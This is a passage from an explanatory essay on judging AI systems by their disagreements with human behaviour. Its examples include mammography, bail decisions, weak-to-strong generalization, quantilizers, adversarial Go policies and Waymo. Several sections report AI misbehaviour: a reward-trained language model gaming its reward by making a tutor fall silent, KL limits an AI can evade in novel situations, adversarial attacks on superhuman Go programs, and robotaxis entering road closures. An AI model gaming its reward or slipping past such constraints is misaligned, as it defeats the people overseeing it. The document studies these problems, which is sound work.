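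The extra recalls were also less accurate in routine use, where 23% of the women had cancer, compared with 59% in the extended pilot. In the pilot, three radiologists read every flagged mammogram, and one of them decided after considering all three opinions. In routine use, each case had a single reader. The threshold and the mix of sites changed too, but the drop is consistent with several opinions being better than one. A third reader who is right on 90% of all mammograms may be right on a much smaller share of those on which the first two readers disagreed.

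### How long to wait for the outcome

Later tests confirmed the cancers in these studies, which is stronger evidence than another opinion. But the number of cancers confirmed depends on how long a team follows the patients. In Hungary, two radiologists working without AI appeared to find 94% of cancers during routine use. Follow-up lasted nine months at most, so the count left out tumors found later.

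*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a stricter standard, following up 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services for 39 months. Of the cancers found by then, the first radiologist had caught only 44%, while Google's software caught 54% with slightly more false alarms. The software also flagged a quarter of the cancers that had surfaced between screening rounds. A single British reader isn't directly comparable with a Hungarian pair, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from the longer follow-up.

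Waiting longer also introduces error, because a tumor found three years later may not have been visible on the original mammogram. In that case the radiologist who called the image clear made no mistake, and an AI that flagged it may have been lucky. Radiologists can check the old image again, though by then they know where the tumor was.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy in Nairobi whose clinician thought he had a cold. After an AI Consult alert flagged his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If the tool had been running silently, the boy would have gone home, and the alert would have looked like another false alarm in the log.

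The selective labels problem is that records contain outcomes only for the actions people took. When the AI would have acted differently, the outcome of its action is missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail. If a judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm would have jailed, the court later learns whether the defendant returned for trial. It can't learn this about a defendant whom the judge jailed and the algorithm would have released.

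Even when the outcome of a single case is known, it is weak evidence of who was right. A defendant with a 30% risk of fleeing will usually return to court, but their return doesn't show that the judge was right to release them. A team can learn which side is right more often by looking at outcomes across a group of similar cases.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly gets around the problem using several years of arrests in New York City. Judges there receive similar mixes of defendants, but some judges release more than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of the other 80 are known because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's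 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this method contraction. It can test an algorithm's decisions to jail people whom the lenient judge released, but not its decisions to release people whom even that judge jailed.

In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. This estimate, the study's best-known result, depends on the further assumption that jailed defendants would have missed court as often as similar defendants who went free. If the judges had noticed warning signs that weren't in the files, the jailed defendants would have been riskier than they looked on paper, and the true gain would be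 smaller.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied the decision to test emergency patients for a heart attack. An algorithm estimated each patient's risk, and the researchers looked for cases where doctors departed from it. When doctors tested a patient the algorithm had rated low-risk, the test result showed who was right. When doctors didn't test a high-risk patient, there was no result, so the researchers used the patient's later health instead.

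Doctors made both kinds of mistake. They tested many predictably low-risk patients, who gained nothing from it, and sent home high-risk patients who later became seriously ill or died. Later illness is an imperfect substitute for a test result because a patient can die of something a heart test wouldn't have found. The researchers therefore also compared hospital shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. Patients don't choose their shift by how much testing is done, so this comparison shows what extra testing achieves. It supported the same conclusion. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

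Both studies depended on people who made different choices in similar cases. A carmaker could use similar differences among drivers, some of whom slow down for a child near the curb while others don't. Engineers could compare what happened next, although cautious drivers may also differ in where and when they drive.

When everyone makes the same choice, this comparison is impossible. One alternative, also described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, is to treat consistent decisions as correct. If every official would reject a certain kind of case, the method assumes that the outcome would have been bad, so it can't distinguish a bias shared by all the officials from expertise. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method that learns from such consistency in simulated decisions about reports of child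 abuse, where officials learn the outcome only if they investigate. The method did best in every simulation except the one designed to represent its failure mode.

A more cautious approach is to report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when a judge sees things the algorithm doesn't, the data generally establish only limits on how well the algorithm would do. A single figure requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for the judges' choices, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. A range such as "the AI was right in between 20% and 60% of these cases" is less informative, but it doesn't rely on those assumptions.

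### Replaying the moment

In driving, a simulator can supply some of the missing outcomes. Engineers rebuild the scene from the car's recording, replace the driver's action with the software's and calculate what follows. They should first simulate what the driver did, because if the simulation doesn't reproduce the recorded events, its results for the software's action can't be trusted.

Who was right often depends on how other people would have reacted. Suppose the software would have braked for a shadow at 6 m/s² while the car was moving at 15 m/s, with a truck 15 meters behind at the same speed. The car would stop in 18.75 meters. If the truck can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 meters plus the distance it covers before its driver reacts. The truck stops 3.75 meters short of the car if its driver reacts in half a second, but hits the car if its driver takes one second.

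The verdict changes at a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, which is well within the normal range for drivers. Engineers can't know how quickly this truck driver would have reacted, but they can run the replay with many plausible reaction times and report how often it ends in a collision. That frequency is usually enough to decide whether the software's braking was a safety signal. Replay is less useful for slow interactions, such as two drivers negotiating a merge, because each response depends on the one before. Hospitals can rarely use replay because predicting how a patient would have responded to a different drug is much harder than predicting how far a truck rolls.

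### When the human label is wrong

Sometimes the dispute has a fixed answer, such as what a photograph shows, and reviewers can look again. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for labels that differed from a trained model's confident predictions. People then looked at each flagged example with both the original label and the model's, and could choose either one, both or neither.

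On average, 51% of the contested labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels in the ten sets were wrong, as were at least 6% of the labels on the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These are minimums because reviewers checked only labels the model had contradicted.

Human answers are more reliable in some fields than in others. Human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies in the hospital quality measures mentioned earlier, but almost none of the disputes over lung nodules.

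The care that went into the original answer probably explains much of this. A paid worker may label a photograph in seconds, while a radiologist's report involves training, time and legal responsibility. The model's accuracy also matters, since a label that differs from the model's output is more likely to be wrong when the model rarely makes mistakes. A team therefore can't use a figure from another field, but it can have reviewers settle a few hundred of its own disagreements, and do so again when the model changes.

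The option to answer "both" or "neither" is worth copying. Without it, reviewers have to say that either the AI or the human was right, even when two drivers could reasonably have done different things or when both answers were dangerous.

### Reviewers' own mistakes

Reviewers who know that a case ended badly tend to judge the decision more harshly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured this in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They asked 112 anesthesiologists to rate the care in cases where a patient had been harmed. Some read that the injury was temporary, and others read an otherwise identical account in which it was permanent. The share who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

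In a review of disagreements, hindsight favors whichever side was lucky. If a driver kept going and nothing happened, the software's choice to brake looks overcautious, even if a pedestrian came within a step of the road. Reviewers can limit this bias by judging the case in two stages. They first see only the information available to the driver and the software at the time, and record a verdict. Then they see what happened. A team needs the first stage to judge whether the decision was reasonable and the second to learn whether the hazard was real.

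A second problem is that reviewers who can see the AI's answer may defer to it, as doctors did in the heart-sound experiment. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a similar pattern among pathologists, whose accuracy rose when a model's suggestion was correct and fell when it was wrong.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) examined the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice when clinicians asked for it. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found harmful advice in 115. In 67 of those, the clinician's final notes reflected that advice at least partly. The review found no patient who came to harm as a result. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all the visits, so they weren't simply accepting everything, but they were poor at telling which advice to ignore.

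Results also depend on who does the reviewing. Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 99 usable outputs from that version and found none unsafe. If the true rate was the 7.8% that the outside physicians found, an audit of that size would find none only about once in 3,000 tries. The visits came from different periods, but the two groups of reviewers probably also had different ideas of what counts as harmful. A company that reviews its own disagreements should have outsiders check a sample.

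Using another AI as the reviewer is faster but can introduce shared errors. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the same visits as the physicians. When judging whether a patient's history contained an error, both models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. But the models' ratings implied that AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 22% and 19%, while the physicians' ratings implied a 13% reduction.

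The models may have been more consistent than the physicians, whose random mistakes would shrink the measured difference. However, AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, so the models may have favored notes that followed advice from a similar model. The language models that Goel and colleagues tested favored answers from models similar to themselves. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add a model from an unrelated company and have several physicians settle the visits on which the models and the first physician disagree.

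People share training too, so hiding the source of each answer won't expose an outdated rule that every reviewer learned in medical school. Streiffer and colleagues warn that their model could reproduce doctors' habitual failure to recognize certain conditions, such as dementia and depression. Reviewers from another country or specialty may catch some of these mistakes. The rest show up only in evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the case, such as a biopsy or a patient's survival.

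## Whether human behavior can judge a system meant to exceed it

Reviewers sometimes find that the AI was right and the human was wrong. If developers build a system that is better than people, most disagreements will be like this, and comparing the system with human behavior may no longer seem useful. The comparison's usefulness depends on how a team uses it.

- As a target, human behavior is what the AI should copy.
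- As a minimum, it is the level the AI must reach before the team lets it act.
- As an alarm, a difference from the human prompts someone to look at the case, without assuming who was right.

Using human behavior as a target holds the AI to the level of the people it copies. Using it as a minimum leaves room for improvement, but it matters whether the AI must meet that minimum on average or in every kind of situation. Using it as an alarm also lets the AI exceed people, but takes more effort as the AI gets better.

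### The cost of the alarm as the AI improves

Suppose people get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, the AI gets 1% wrong, and their errors are independent. The AI alone is wrong in 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95% of cases, and the human alone in 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95%. They therefore disagree on 5.9% of cases, and the AI is wrong in 16% of those. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, per 100,000 decisions.

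| AI's error rate | Disagreements | AI at fault | Share of disagreements | Reviews per AI error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 4,750 | 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 5,900 | 950 | 16% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 5,090 | 95 | 2% | 54 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | about 10 | 0.2% | 527 |

In every row, the disagreements contain 95% of the AI's errors, because the human is right on 95% of the cases the AI gets wrong. But the number of disagreements never falls much below 5,000, since people still make their own mistakes. As the AI improves, a team therefore has to review more disagreements to find each AI error, though this still takes far fewer reviews than checking random cases. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding one AI error would take 1,000 reviews of random cases, about 19 times as many as with disagreements.

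Reviewers' own mistakes become a problem sooner. If reviewers misjudge 5% of disagreements and the AI's error rate is 0.1%, they would correctly blame the AI in about 90 cases and wrongly blame it in about 250. Most of the apparent faults would be false, so the team would need a second opinion on each one before changing the software.

Copying the human would make an AI worse if it already makes fewer errors than the human. If the AI with a 1% error rate learned to give the human's answer in every disagreement, it would correct 950 errors but add 4,950, and its error rate would rise to the human's 5%. The same training would help an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, so a method that worked early in development can do harm later.

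Disagreements are well suited to checking whether the AI meets a minimum, provided someone finds out who was right. Mistakes that both make add equally to both error rates, so they cancel out of the comparison:

human error rate − AI error rate = share of cases where only the human is wrong − share where only the AI is wrong

For the AI with a 1% error rate, this gives 4.95% − 0.95% = 4 percentage points. The formula holds even if the errors are not independent. It shows which of the two is better and by how much, but not how often either is wrong.

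### When people and the AI fail on the same cases

The alarm depends much more on how independent the human's errors are of the AI's. The next table holds the human error rate at 5% and the AI's at 1%, and varies only how many of the AI's errors the human also makes.

| AI errors the human also makes | Disagreements per 100,000 | AI at fault | AI errors the alarm misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 5,900 | 950 | 50 |
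| 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 90% | 4,200 | 100 | 900 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the AI is much better than people, and comparing its behavior with theirs reveals none of its remaining errors. The log looks reassuring because it contains fewer disagreements than before.

Better-than-human systems can share many mistakes with people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on recognizing objects from their silhouettes and compared each model's errors with those of ten people. Their measure, like CAPA, counts only agreement beyond chance.

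Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Four of those 34 shared errors with people about as much as people did with each other. The other 30 shared fewer, but their median level of shared errors was still 78% of the human level. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how closely its errors resembled people's. The test used only 80 silhouettes.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on a task closer to a real job, detecting AI-generated images that someone might submit as legal evidence. In which images they judged correctly, people and each model had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.34, while the models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 with one another. A person is therefore a better check on one of these models than another model is.

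Even when the correlation between human and AI errors is only 0.26, comparing their behavior can miss many of the AI's errors. If a person is wrong 5% of the time and an AI is wrong 1% of the time, the person would share about 60% of the AI's errors at that correlation, and nearly 80% at 0.34. Correlations may change as error rates fall, so a team should measure the overlap on its own cases, using later outcomes or another source that doesn't rely on the same human judgment.

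Other tests suggest that people and machines have different weaknesses. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that one person's wrong answer about a distorted image predicted another person's answer better than it predicted any model's. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on mathematics and reasoning questions and best on questions about images, while the reverse was true of 18 language models. The models almost always solved logical deductions, which people found hardest, but often failed to count objects or read text in a picture.

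The people and the models in that test answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. That order still suggests where human behavior is most useful as a safety signal. A disagreement about what is in front of a car deserves more attention than one about a long calculation, even if the AI is better overall.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

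When an AI improves on people, its disagreements with them are less informative about its faults. Some researchers have asked whether disagreement could instead measure the improvement. They began with the related question of whether a capable AI can outperform the less capable teachers it learns from.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human teacher. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. A much larger model then learned from those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, the researchers also trained the large model on correct answers. They measured success by the share of the gap it recovered:

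performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60%, so it would recover none of the gap.

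The students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half the gap with a far weaker teacher, at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was only somewhat weaker, and almost nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

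The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. A student often agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right, so it must have agreed with some of the teacher's wrong answers. On the preference task, when the student was far stronger than its teacher, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the teacher's errors.

Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's agreement with the teacher fell mainly on examples the teacher had mislabeled. Larger students also copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones. In these cases, more disagreement with the teacher indicated a better student.

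Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison with human teachers. The student had already read large amounts of human text, so it may have learned the tasks from better sources than its teacher. Future models may also imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's mistakes, because human behavior is so common in their training data.

### When disagreement measures improvement

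Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions, the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount they disagree:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

All three quantities are average squared differences. The theorem has four conditions:

- The answers are numbers, such as a distance, rather than categories.
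- The rules the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also a rule it can learn.
- The correct rule is in that set.
- The student finds the rule in the set that best fits the teacher's answers over all cases.

Suppose a program learns how large a gap to leave behind the car in front. The correct gap is the distance the car travels in two seconds, and the program can learn any rule of the form "gap = constant × speed." The human teacher's gaps are somewhat too long. If both speeds in the table are equally common, the constant that best fits the teacher's gaps is 2.2 seconds.

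| Speed | Correct gap | Teacher's gap | Student's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 26 m | 22 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 42 m | 44 m |

The teacher's average squared error is (6² + 2²)/2 = 20, and the student's is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. Their average squared disagreement is (4² + 2²)/2 = 10, which equals the improvement. The student improved because no rule of its form could reproduce the teacher's inconsistency. At 20 m/s, however, the student's gap is further from the correct one than the teacher's, so a student can improve on average and still do worse at some speeds.

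The proof is geometric. If every possible rule is a point in space, the student's rule is the point in its set closest to the teacher's. The lines from the student's rule to the teacher's rule and to the correct rule meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher's rule to the correct rule is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

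The result does not cover consistent mistakes that the student can learn. If the teacher always left a 2.4-second gap, the student would copy it exactly, so the two would never disagree and the student would do no better than the teacher.

It also doesn't apply if the student can't learn the correct rule. Suppose the correct gaps were 20 and 50 meters, and the teacher always chose them. The student's best fit would be 2.4 seconds, giving 24 and 48 meters. The disagreement would again be 10, but now it would measure how much worse the student was than its teacher.

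Charikar and colleagues found this reversal in their experiments. On artificial data, molecular properties and essay grades, the student's gain roughly matched the disagreement when the student had the better internal representation of the data. When they swapped the roles, the disagreement roughly matched how much worse the student did. The same thing happened when a larger network had too little data for its initial training and learned a worse representation than a smaller one. The size of a disagreement therefore measures improvement only if there is already reason to believe that the student is better.

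For yes-or-no decisions, an AI's improvement over a person can't exceed the rate at which they disagree. The AI can do better only on cases where they differ, and it may be wrong on some of those. In the earlier example, they disagreed on 5.9% of cases and the AI's error rate was 4 percentage points lower, so counting every disagreement as an improvement would have overstated the gain by nearly half.

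The theorem also concerns a student that learned from the teacher it disagrees with. Driving software may have learned partly from simulation or from other drivers, so the theorem doesn't show that the software's differences from the person in the car are improvements.

### Later theory and tests

Several papers relax the conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to errors in the probabilities that classification systems predict. This requires changing the usual training objective, and even then accuracy may not improve. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related limit on the average error without requiring the set of rules to be convex or to contain a correct one. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that a poor teacher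 limits how good the student can become, and that too much training on the teacher's labels leads the student to copy the teacher's errors.

In 180 training runs, Goel and colleagues found that student models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the teacher's, which fits the idea that student and teacher contribute different knowledge. If AI and human errors become more alike, people will be less useful both for teaching AI and for noticing its mistakes.

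*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students trained on a weak teacher's labels for unfamiliar data. The student did worse than its teacher in 11 of 19 tests with different kinds of image corruption. This is a concern for safety work because the most important disagreements often come from situations that are unfamiliar to the driver too.

In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, AI agents searched for better training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five more days.

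One of the agents' best methods, which recovered 93%, looked inside the student for signs of which answer it represented as true. If that answer conflicted with the teacher's label, the method gave the example very little weight in training, since at least one of the two had to be wrong. A carmaker could treat disputed human decisions the same way in training, but it should still send them for review, because in some of them the human will have been right and the software dangerous.

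The gains did not always carry over to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse. The researchers found no significant improvement when they tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system. A strong student can learn more than its teacher knows, but developers can't yet rely on this in a new setting.

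### Starting from what people do

Another argument for human behavior is safety. People rarely do anything catastrophic in ordinary work, so an AI that stays close to their behavior should rarely do so either. An AI that looks for the highest-scoring action has no such protection if its score leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that is scored on making money in the stock market but not on whether it causes a crash.

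Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions people might take by its own score, then picks at random from the top share, *q*, in proportion to how often people take each one. With *q* at 10%, it chooses from the best-scoring tenth of human behavior. It does better than a typical person by its own score but never takes an action that no person would take.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is for people. For any kind of harm, including harm the designers never thought of, this gives

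expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from people

If one in 100,000 human merges onto a highway causes a serious crash, the quantilizer with *q* at 10% would cause a serious crash in at most one in 10,000 merges. It would reach that limit only if every crash-causing merge ranked in the top tenth. With *q* at 1%, the limit is one in 1,000. A smaller *q* allows higher scores but weakens the protection.

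The limit is never lower than the human rate of harm, so it can't show that a car is safer than people. It also weakens quickly if the system makes many choices separately. With *q* at 50%, a particular sequence of ten choices could be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it is for people. To keep the original limit, the system has to rank whole plans instead of single actions.

### When the AI has to learn what people would do

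The quantilizer's guarantee also assumes that the system knows how often people take each action. In practice, it would have to learn this from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to a learned imitation of people can fail even if the people are safe.

They studied a limit that developers of language models commonly use when training a model to earn a reward. It measures how far the model's behavior has moved from an imitator's, using a quantity called KL divergence:

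KL divergence = Σ (AI's probability of an action) × ln(AI's probability / imitator's probability)

The sum runs over the possible actions. If the AI always takes an action to which the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the imitator assigns the action zero probability, the penalty is infinite. Suppose people would never drive around a barrier at a new kind of roadworks. An imitator with no examples of such roadworks can't rule this out, and might assign it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The AI could then drive around the barrier every time for a penalty of 6.9, although with a perfect imitator the penalty would be infinite.

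A careful imitator has to allow for many possibilities in a new situation, and training for reward can select whichever scores best. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for an idealized imitator, an AI can reach a nearly maximal score with little penalty once something simple and unprecedented happens. Adding more examples of human behavior reduces the problem extremely slowly, because new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

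They also tested part of the argument on a language model that wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. When its total KL divergence from the imitator was limited to 20 per conversation, the model learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and avoided negative replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the teacher had been silent a few times, the imitator also predicted silence.

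Another language model preferred the original teacher in 89% of comparisons. The behavior was unhelpful rather than catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems were too weak to test the whole theory. But the result shows that a small average distance from an imitator doesn't guarantee human-like behavior.

The proposed solution uses the cautious learner from the 2021 work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. An AI that stays close to this learner also stays close to the person, provided the true model of the person is among the plausible ones. If one plausible model gives zero probability to a driver going around the barrier, the AI can't do it and has to ask for help.

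Nobody has found a practical way to build this for large models, and it would rule out some good actions because people might never take them. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best possible. Human behavior can therefore be a cautious starting point for a better system, though this sacrifices some of the improvement.

### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

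A system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that almost anyone would avoid. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo when it was set to play at a superhuman level, but they lost to human amateurs.

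The most reliable attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and fail to detect the danger to it until it is too late. Human experts learned to use the same strategy against several superhuman programs. A novice can learn to defend against it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and KataGo against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each one. The defending program is stronger when it uses more search steps per move.

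| Defense | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Examples of the attack, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, against the final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped KataGo beat the attacks it had trained on, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps. But variations that a person would hardly notice defeated it again. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

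Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. A program must therefore meet the human minimum in each situation rather than on average, and none of the defended programs did. The attackers deliberately searched for weaknesses, unlike drivers in ordinary traffic, so their win rates don't indicate how often a car would fail. But the results show that a high average is weak evidence of how a system handles unusual cases.

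Such failures can be easy to find if a team sorts disagreements by situation. Suppose an AI is wrong on about 0.1% of all cases but on half the cases of one rare type, while people are wrong on 5% of cases both overall and within that type. The AI is then at fault in only 2% of all disagreements, but in 95% of those within the rare type. Reviewing a few disagreements of that type would reveal the problem, but reviewing the same number from across the whole log would probably miss it.

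### Waymo's crash record and freeway ban

Waymo's robotaxis are a similar example on public roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. This is strong evidence that the cars meet the human minimum on average.

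On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard." Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on city streets.

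Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. But the regulator said that cars continued to enter closures, so, as with KataGo, fixing known cases did not remove the whole problem.

The company said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They therefore added nothing to its crash figures, even though driving into a closure could put road workers at risk. Because the crash record measures harm that has already happened, it doesn't contradict a ban that responds to a specific danger.

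Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the average has another weakness because Waymo keeps changing its software, and older versions drove many of those miles. He considers human drivers a reasonable starting point for measuring safety, but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

Comparing software with human drivers is a good way to detect mistakes such as entering a marked closure. Most drivers follow the cones, so if software running silently in their cars planned to go through, its plan would clearly differ from what they did. If a driver also entered the closure, the comparison would miss the fault, but comparing many drivers at the same place would probably reveal it. The public accounts don't show whether Waymo makes such comparisons.

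A company could also apply the human minimum separately to closures. Suppose people wrongly enter one in 10,000 of the closures they encounter. To be 95% confident that its software was no worse, the company would need about 30,000 encounters without a wrong entry, and it would have to start again after a major software change. It can't collect that much evidence for every rare situation, and for some dangers the human rate is too high to be an acceptable minimum. In those cases, it needs a standard that doesn't come from recorded human behavior, such as a rule that cars must never enter a marked closure.

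## Standards other than recorded human behavior

Engineers can automatically check the software's planned path against a rule such as "never enter a marked closure", and a violation counts even if the driver made the same mistake. But few situations have such a clear rule, and following one can be wrong in an emergency. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may have good reason to partly leave the road to avoid a crash. Teams therefore also use models of an ideal driver, paths that people have rated, crash rates for large groups of drivers, and checks on whether an AI's decisions are consistent with each other.

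### Waymo's always-attentive driver

A recorded driver may have been tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's NIEON model (short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict") instead simulates a sober driver who is always watching the danger, which makes it more consistent than any real driver.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo built it. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

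reaction time = *a* + *b* × (time from the first sign of danger until it is obvious)

Waymo sets *a* and *b* from recordings of attentive drivers in crashes and near-crashes. With invented values of 0.4 seconds for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the model reacts after 0.6 seconds to a danger that becomes obvious in 0.4 seconds, and after 1.4 seconds to one that becomes obvious in two seconds. The model then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², in a straight line or while swerving left or right.

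The researchers, who work at Waymo, tested the attentive driver model on reconstructions of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona. In 36 simulations, Waymo's software replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake and could have avoided the crash. The software avoided 20 of these crashes without emergency action, for example by slowing down early. Of the other 16, the software avoided 12 and the model avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%.

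All six of the driver model's crashes involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them the model hadn't started to brake or steer by the time of impact. The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. But it avoided only two more crashes than the model, and Waymo developed the software, the driver model and the simulator.

The model also tests only the emergency response. It takes over at the software's current speed and position, so it can't show that the software should have slowed down earlier. In one reconstruction, the original driver was traveling just below the speed limit, while the software drove at the limit. The model started at the higher speed, and its simulated crash carried a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real one.

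Waymo also uses the model as a pass mark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated emergencies that the company ran before operating without drivers in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo sorted the emergencies into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, the software had to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries. Waymo gave the model faster reactions in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which made the test stricter there.

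Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with pedestrians, although a group's overall result can still hide a single bad case. Waymo doesn't require the software to beat the model in every case, partly because the model tries braking and swerving each way and keeps the best result, while a person has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out.

The test also covers only situations someone has added to the collection. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments in road tests when the safety driver had taken over. The collection didn't cover 106 of them (25%), and nearly half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo then added similar scenarios.

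A team could examine a disagreement from silent running by replaying the scene with such a model in the driver's place. If the real driver nearly hit a pedestrian and the model would have stopped in good time, the driver's late braking is a poor standard for judging the software.

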